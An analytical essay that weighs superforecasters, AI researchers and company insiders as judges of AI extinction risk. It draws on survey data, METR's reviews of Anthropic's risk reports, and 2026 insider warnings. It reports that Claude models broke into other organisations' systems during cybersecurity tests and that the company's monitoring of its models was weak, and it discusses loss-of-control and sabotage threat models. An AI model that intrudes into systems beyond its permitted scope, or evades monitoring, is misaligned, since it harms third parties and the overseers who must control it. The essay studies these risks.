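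Many people would say that humanity's future is worth more than 95 years of present wellbeing, but wouldn't know whether it is worth more than 19,000. The lowest long-run discount rate in the official 2023 US guidance that Clancy cites is 1.1% a year, which makes the future worth roughly 130 years under his assumptions about growth. A government that used this rate would want to speed up science if it believed the superforecasters, but not if it believed the experts. Someone who doesn't discount the future might reject faster science on either group's figures, since even a tiny chance that humanity settles the galaxy would make the future worth far more than 19,000 years.

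Clancy gives the superforecasters 3 to 1 odds of being right. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, after allowing for the possibilities that the dangerous discoveries have already been made and that faster science would reduce the risk. He offers three arguments for the 3 to 1 odds, none of which depends on biology alone.

### People who predicted others well gave lower risks

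Clancy first points to intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well participants predicted other people's answers. The tournament's organisers sorted participants into fifths on this measure and compared their estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100. The best fifth of superforecasters put the risk at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy reasons that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments, so their views deserve more weight.

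The pattern also appears for AI. Hadshar reports that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task gave a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. So the AI experts who best understood what others thought gave a lower median than superforecasters as a whole, though there were only five of these experts.

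The measure may not identify people who are right about AI. It may reward conformity, because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone who assumes this will predict the group well if their own opinion is typical and badly if it is unusual, whether or not that opinion is right. A physicist who correctly expected in 1939 that there would be an atomic bomb within six years might have done poorly at guessing what other physicists expected.

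If conformity were the only cause, the best predictors would be close to their own group's median, but the best experts gave 1.1% when the experts' median was 6%. This supports Clancy, but the scoring could also produce this result. Suppose two people each assume that superforecasters share their own estimate of extinction risk, and the superforecasters' median is 1%. The person whose estimate is 30% misses by 29 percentage points, while the person whose estimate is 0.01% misses by less than one point. If the scoring counts errors in percentage points, it penalises the more worried person far more for the same mistake.

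The comparison between the two groups is weaker still. Superforecasters did better overall, but Hadshar notes that they and the experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. Some evidence suggests that people who predict others' forecasts well also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true for distant events.

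### People who feared AI also feared asteroids

Clancy also argues that some people's risk estimates may reflect general pessimism as well as evidence. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Knowledge of AI shouldn't account for this 14-fold difference, because it has no bearing on natural risks.

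The correlation doesn't show whether the most worried third were too gloomy or the least worried third too complacent. On natural disasters, the superforecasters' median was 0.05%. The most worried third gave about three times that figure and the least worried third gave a fifth of it, so if the superforecasters are the standard, the people who worried least about AI were proportionally further off.

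The thirds also mix superforecasters with experts, and the two groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from natural causes were almost identical. Extinction is a different question from the death of 10% of humanity, but this result still makes it hard to attribute the experts' higher AI estimates to their being more pessimistic in general.

Clancy argues that the experts are the biased ones, partly because of how people join each group. People who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them and become experts, but he sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would be more likely to enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general also find out when events prove them wrong, while experts may never get such feedback.

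The first half of this argument is convincing, and it probably applies to AI safety at least as well as to biosecurity, because many people enter the field out of concern. The second half doesn't account for how tournaments work. Most dramatic events don't happen in any given few months, so forecasters who tend to expect the status quo will often do well, and underestimating rare disasters barely worsens their scores. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster always says 0.1%, the mistake adds an average of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008 to the forecaster's Brier score, about a thousandth of the superforecasters' mean of 0.093. Tournament feedback can correct a forecaster who says 40% when the answer should be 60%, but it is almost useless for correcting a tenfold error about something very unlikely.

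This means that selection could have biased both groups by unknown amounts, not that superforecasters are too optimistic about AI. Rodriguez and Harris reported that Karger was similarly undecided. He said that the superforecasters might not know enough about the subject or that the experts might be biased towards high estimates.

### Experts' record on comparable questions

Clancy's last argument is about accuracy, though he calls the evidence scant. He cites a 2023 study by Rhys, who paid academics and superforecasters to predict the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true effect, which suggests they had a better sense of how much they didn't know. That skill matters more for AI risk than a good best guess, but unlike AI catastrophes,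 the effects of development programmes have a long history of measurement.

A 2014 report by Gary Ackerman is closer to the subject. Ackerman asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out attacks with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up their probabilities to get the expected number of attacks, which was 1.23 using the low ends of their ranges, 2.75 using the midpoints and 5.4 using the high ends. There was apparently one attack in that period. Clancy takes this as modest support for the superforecasters, because their median on biological risk in the 2022 tournament was close to the low end of the experts' answers.

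Ackerman's study is very modest evidence that experts overestimate such risks. If attacks are independent, there was about a 24% chance of seeing one or none even if the midpoints were exactly right. A single attack is only about twice as likely under the low figures as under the midpoints. The study also included no superforecasters, so it is not evidence that anyone else does better. Even if the experts did overestimate the number of attacks by a factor of 2.75, this would explain little of the 143-fold gap over extinction. It would matter more for the gap over AI-caused extinction, which is only eightfold, if AI experts made the same error.

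A third piece of evidence, which Clancy does not discuss, comes from Tetlock himself and points the other way. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to predict events up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score the answers. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They had suspected that proliferation experts would raise too many false alarms, since frightening forecasts make their field look important. Specialists had no advantage at predicting changes to national borders, where accuracy declined faster with time.

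The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the generalists were not superforecasters. The result also depended on which rare events happened to occur. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

The contrast between forecasting weapons and forecasting borders is still useful for AI. A proliferation specialist may know how hard it is to enrich uranium and how far a country has got, and this knowledge stays relevant for decades. Border changes depend more on politics, where years of study seem to help less. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what the systems will be able to do, which resembles the weapons question. It also depends partly on how governments and companies respond, and a well-informed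 generalist may predict that as well as anyone who builds the systems.

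## The case for AI researchers

The proliferation specialists in Tetlock's long-range study may have done well because they knew how countries build nuclear weapons. AI researchers similarly know how developers train AI systems, how the systems fail and what limits their growth. This knowledge should matter most where there are few useful historical comparisons. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an unprecedented process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a still better one. AI companies are starting to pursue this, and Conitzer argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. The lack of a framework handicaps researchers too, but they at least know what today's systems can do.

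### What to compare AI with

A forecaster who starts from a base rate has to decide which past events are similar enough to count. This is the reference-class problem, and for AI the choice can largely determine the estimate before the forecaster looks at the technology.

Suppose a forecaster lists 50 major technologies since the steam engine, none of which has killed a tenth of humanity. Laplace's rule of succession can turn that record into a probability. It adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so the forecast is never exactly 0% or 100%. Zero catastrophes in 50 becomes 1 in 52, or about 2%. A second forecaster sees AI as a new kind of intelligent agent and looks at what happened when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world. At least four other kinds of human were alive then, including the Neanderthals, and all of them died out. The same rule turns four out of four into five out of six,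 or 83%.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. No earlier technology could make its own plans, and scientists still dispute how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. To choose between the comparisons, a forecaster has to judge whether advanced AI will behave more like a machine its users control or more like a rival, which depends largely on how developers train it.

New evidence doesn't quickly remove the difference. Evidence that is ten times as likely in a world where AI is dangerous as in one where it is safe would move the first forecaster from 2% to 16% and the second from 83% to 98%. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) doubts that people will ever agree on such starting odds. Scientists get around the problem by gathering so much evidence that the starting odds stop mattering, but nobody has that much evidence about AI catastrophe.

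AI researchers can directly examine how AI might cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects a loss of control if developers build superintelligent AI without better alignment, and warns that most people could then die. No base rate can show whether today's alignment methods will work on much more capable systems, but someone who has trained AI systems and watched them fail has at least some evidence.

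### What researchers think of the mechanism

The most detailed answers come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey published first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50. Of those they reached, 2,778 people (15%) took part.

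Many respondents accepted parts of Christiano's argument. One question was about the worry that an advanced AI system would follow its instructions to the letter and miss what people wanted. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Most (82%) expected at least some AI systems in 2043 to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 could learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

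Researchers were more doubtful on other points, so technical knowledge doesn't always push estimates up. The survey listed eleven traits that AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent considered only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. A well-known argument that AI could cause extinction depends most on that trait. The median respondent also put the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI at 20%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey, in which 76% of 475 members of an AI researchers' association thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human abilities.

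### Fifty years of surveys

Researchers already disagreed about the danger in the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from that period. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

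Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012–13, and 170 replied. The mean probability they gave for an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived, was 18%, but the mean among the most-cited AI authors was 8%. Later surveys asked published researchers about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", also assuming that human-level AI would arrive at some point. A separate team ran the 2019 survey, which 524 researchers answered. The last column shows the year by which respondents as a group expected a 50% chance of human-level AI, and dashes mark missing figures.

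| Survey | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Mean | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | – | 18% | 2040 |
| 2016 | 5% | – | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 2047 |

The 2012–13 date isn't comparable with the others, because that survey's definition only required AI to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. From 2016, the definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

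In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. About two-thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 without asking for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of answers named existential risk, compared with 5.1% for hype and 10.6% for malicious use, the most common answer. These answers can be consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But a literal 5% chance of extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, so it is surprising that so few put it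 first. Many of those who answer 5% may be thinking of something milder than extinction, or may not have considered how many deaths that implies.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Opinion seems to have moved towards caution, though the 2023 question didn't offer stopping as an option. Support for a slowdown is also a poor substitute for an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since researchers might want one because of job losses or cyberattacks.

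### How much the wording matters

The 5% median is less reliable than its repeated appearance in the table suggests. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| What would cause it | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
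| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for all AI advances, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. The question about extremely bad outcomes covers a broader range of disasters and assumes that human-level AI arrives. Both should raise the estimate, but the mean was only 9%, possibly because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including good ones.

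Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply only by 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. The even-chance date for human-level AI was 34 years away when respondents were asked for the chance by a given year, and 17 years away when they were asked for the year in which the chance would reach a given level.

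In a study by the 2022 tournament's organisers, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave the far lower figures after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods replies that researchers who really meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but it is less reassuring about whether people have a stable probability in mind before they are asked.

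O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask for probabilities. Drawing on the sociology of technology, they argue that people who work closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, and that surveys asking for percentages hide this uncertainty.

### Building AI and predicting its effects

Even a researcher who understands AI systems perfectly may be a poor judge of what society will do with them. A catastrophe requires not only dangerous systems but also companies that deploy them, governments that fail to stop them and people who fail to contain the damage. Suppose a researcher correctly puts the chance of dangerous systems at 50%, but puts the chance that society would fail to cope with them at 20% when it is really 2%. The researcher's overall estimate would be 10% when it should be 1%. An error of that size about society's response would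 be enough to explain the whole eightfold gap in extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament.

Grace and colleagues accept much of this objection. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. Only 10.3% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. AI Impacts uses this result to show that worried researchers had not inflated the median, and it is good evidence for that. But it also weakens the argument from domain knowledge, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as the whole group.

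### Researchers' forecasts of their own field

Grace and colleagues are also cautious about how well researchers can predict the technology itself, although one might expect researchers to do better there. They cite Savage and colleagues (2021) and Tetlock as evidence that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly.

AI researchers' record supports that caution. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, 100 of 123 participants said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The 2023 survey's date fits that pattern, at 24 years ahead, but the 2016 survey's date was 45 years ahead.

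The forecast date for human-level AI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Revising a forecast after surprising news is sensible, but the size of the revision suggests that most researchers had not expected what a few of their colleagues were about to build. The median risk estimate stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, even though researchers now expected human-level AI much sooner. The risk question assumed that such AI would arrive eventually, so the estimates did not have to change with the date, but an earlier arrival leaves less time to make it safe.

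Even descriptions of what AI can already do go out of date quickly. Grace and colleagues note that in April 2024 the AI Index, a report on progress in the field, still reported that AI trailed humans in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, the researcher Stephanie Chan describes being surprised by the pace of AI every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions".

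In 2022, experts expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did, but that is no longer always the case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports both groups' forecasts, made in spring 2026, of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2028. This result doesn't show that superforecasters are better judges of the technology, because experts have predicted some other AI benchmarks more accurately.

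### Knowing the mechanism early

A weak forecaster can know about a mechanism that a good forecaster has missed. Cotra gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Scientists reached a rough consensus on global warming only about eighty years later. Arrhenius needed to understand what carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere, and a record of predicting elections accurately would not have improved his estimate. Someone who started from the base rate of past human effects on the climate would probably have dismissed the idea.

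A superforecaster's estimate can be too low because of the same arithmetic that makes a researcher's too high. If the true chance of dangerous systems is 50%, but a superforecaster who doubts the technical argument puts it at 5%, their final estimate will be a tenth of what it should be, however well they understand governments and companies.

Arrhenius is a flawed model because we remember him for being right. People in 1896 could not easily tell his calculation from other scientists' mistaken alarms, and a policymaker today has the same difficulty with Christiano. But others could check Arrhenius's reasoning, because his figure followed from physical assumptions they could test one at a time. A survey median of 5% comes with no such assumptions, so researchers' knowledge is more useful when they estimate the technical steps separately and explain each one.

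## The case for industry insiders and the problem of their incentives

Outside researchers can usually study a frontier model only after a company releases it. By then, people inside the company may have worked with it for months. They hear about incidents that the company hasn't announced, and they know which safeguards work in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models, including one identified only as "Model 2". Someone who works with such a system every day could reasonably give a different estimate from a professor who has never seen it, even if neither is a skilled forecaster.

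### What outsiders do not see

The best evidence that this private information matters comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, because its staff have read material that Anthropic withheld from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

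The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

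METR published two more reviews in November, after much wider access than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusions.

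*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In the second November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

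In both cases, the private evidence was somewhat more worrying than the public evidence, which supports giving insiders extra weight. But the reviewers who saw it accepted the company's rating of "low" for existing models. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

The information gap also varies by subject. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' help. METR said that, apart from some exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

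*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Such ties could make reviewers lenient or lead them to share the employees' fears. Leniency can't easily explain the finding about weak monitoring, which was unwelcome to Anthropic, but shared fears might have contributed to it.

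Insiders can also be unaware of incidents at their own company. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems in three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Even a well-placed employee's view of the risk would have left it out for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

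Like AI researchers, insiders have no special knowledge of how the rest of society would respond. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that the danger from an engineered virus depends on fields other than AI. Companies test how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited worrying results. But those tests don't measure how well governments would contain an outbreak.

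### What insiders have said

In 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This is the top of the 10–25% range he had earlier given for a civilization-scale catastrophe.

The best-known warnings came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). His posts accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger. The two are Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, and Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.

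Later that month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave an estimate in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, quotes him as calling the figure "ridiculously high".

| Speaker | Position | Date | Estimate or warning | Period | Reported by |
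|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher leaving Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Team leader, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | ">10%" chance that AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | Axios |
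| Samuel Marks | Team leader, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | "in the next few years" | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | New board member, OpenAI | September 2026 | "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control | "in the very near term" | Chivers |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction | None given | The Jerusalem Post |

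Only Hubinger gave a defined outcome, a number and a date. Coxon's "could" is consistent with a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Benthall asks what Marks could mean by an outcome "similarly bad" to human extinction. The six statements are therefore too different to average into an insider estimate. Such figures may also be only gut feelings, as the former Google researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls them in Scribner.

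The two extinction figures are also less unusual than the reaction to them suggested. Nearly half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Nanda's estimate, which has no time limit, is therefore fairly ordinary, although it is for extinction alone. Hubinger's is more extreme because it covers only ten years.

### Low risk today and over 10% within a decade

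AI companies' official findings sound far less alarming. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that autonomous actions by models then in use would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Less than a year later, Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, gave his figure of more than 10%.

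The two assessments are compatible because they cover different periods and different systems. The official finding covered the models one company had deployed by summer 2025, while Hubinger's estimate covers every AI system any company might build by about 2036. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% in the first year and grew by half each year as the systems became more capable, it would reach 3.8% in the tenth year, and the total chance over the decade would be about 11%. Someone who believed this could honestly call today's risk very low and still say "over 10% within a decade".

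METR's reasoning in October is consistent with this. If today's models are safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a finding of low risk won't necessarily apply to their successors. Anthropic acknowledges this too, and says one limitation of its assessment is that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow. By August 2026 it had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

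Official ratings can help a regulator decide whether a company should withdraw a current model, but they are little help in deciding whether governments should restrict the models that companies plan to build next. The ratings are also vague, because "low" doesn't correspond to a particular probability, and the evidence for them has sometimes been weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

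### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Whether a warning is good evidence depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that AI companies are on course for a catastrophe. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three kinds of warning would change this estimate.

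| Warning | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk statement in a share prospectus | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Chief executive's interview | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Resignation in protest | 20% | 2% | 34% |

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic planned to tell investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in prospectuses partly because investors can sue over risks that a company failed to disclose. The statement shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning, but it is almost no evidence of the risk's size, because the company would include it whether the risk was large or small.

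A resignation is more persuasive because few people give up a well-paid job to promote a claim they don't believe, but it is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that staff resign in protest ten times as often when the danger is real. If 80% of a company's researchers would be deeply worried in a dangerous world and 40% would be just as worried in a safe one, sincere worry is only twice as likely when the danger is real. Proving that a speaker is sincere would then raise the listener's estimate from 5% to only about 10%.

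The number of people who could have spoken matters too. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the world is safe and a 1% chance if it is dangerous. At least one such resignation is almost certain in the dangerous world, but it is also 99% likely in the safe one, so learning that someone resigned is very weak evidence of danger. The number of resignations would be much better evidence, since the expected number is five in the safe world and 50 in the dangerous one.

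Insiders sometimes raise false alarms. Newport, a computer scientist who criticised the September statements, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That didn't happen, and people had far less reason to remember the engineer than if the prediction had come true.

Listeners can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose there are three independent warnings, each three times as likely to be given if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning would raise an estimate from 5% to 14%, and all three would raise it to 59%. But Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, worked at the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence, so the listener's estimate should end up much closer to 14% than to 59%.

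### What each motive predicts

Insiders have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. Listing these motives can't show which are stronger, but each would lead insiders to behave somewhat differently.

An alarming forecast can be good publicity because it implies that the technology is powerful. If companies were using fear as advertising, we would expect their staff to describe impressive abilities and assure customers that these were under control. Hubinger wrote instead that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is poor advertising for a company that promotes itself as the careful one, though it still draws attention to how powerful the company expects its products to become.

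Critics also suspect that large AI companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If so, the companies should support strict regulation, but their record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Calvin pointed to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a company's models. The draft looks self-interested, but it seems meant to limit regulation of Anthropic itself, and a company that exaggerates danger to bring in strict rules probably wouldn't want to make them so hard to enforce.

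The motives for understating the danger are more conventional. A company that admits to a serious hazard may lower its share price, invite lawsuits and alarm lawmakers. Calvin gave the example of a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed the incidents where Claude had hacked outside organisations to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In its own assessment, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned, and it later walked the letter back. Anthropic had given the more reassuring account to the people who could regulate it, as one would expect if it wanted to avoid alarming them.

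Anthropic has published embarrassing facts about itself, although fear of liability should also lead companies to leave such facts out of their reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several disclosures in the August document that the company was not obliged to make. One was that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Another was that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Neither advertising nor concealment explains these disclosures well.

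Employees face pressures of their own. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms, but social pressure is harder to remove. Participants in the Palisade videos said that AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Where such pressures are strong, employees' silence is weak evidence that AI is safe, because worried employees would often keep quiet too.

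### Executives and their employees

In the posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Marks agreed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If warnings were mainly marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, not less, since they manage the company's image and usually own more of its shares.

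These accounts count against the marketing explanation, but both come from worried employees describing what other people believe, and those employees may talk more with people who share their concerns. The public estimates can't settle the matter, because Amodei's 25% is higher than Hubinger's figure but covers a broader outcome, with no date. An anonymous survey that asked executives and junior staff the same question would be a much better test.

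Executives' actions may be more informative than their statements, because actions can cost money. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed choices he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, including delaying its Mythos model, blocking many requests about biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the removal of a commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Mowshowitz accepts that many of the choices Amodei listed were costly, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

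The two lists deserve different weights. An executive who thought the danger was trivial would have had little reason to delay a valuable product, so the delay is some evidence of real concern. The computing deals are consistent with either belief. An executive who saw no danger would buy expensive hardware, and so would one following what Amodei calls a "race to the top", his strategy of raising safety standards across the industry from a leading position. Removing the commitment to stop is harder to explain if leaders expect a catastrophe, though Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

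### Warnings ten weeks before a share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon resigned. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the base offering at about $81 billion. Benthall and others noticed that talk of extinction had returned just as AI companies prepared to sell shares. According to Axios, many people read Hubinger's post as either a disastrous mistake or calculated "fear marketing".

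The critics have a reasonable point. Many employees of AI companies own shares, and investors may pay more for a company that seems close to building the most powerful technology in history. This incentive can work even if employees are sincere, because a company can hire people who are already worried and let them speak freely when the attention is useful.

But people had been giving much the same warning for a long time, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. If insiders issue warnings every few months, some will come shortly before any major event, so the timing proves little. The trigger was also an odd choice for a publicity campaign, because a company about to sell shares doesn't normally want its researchers to leave. Coxon said that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to TechSpot, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic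 worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

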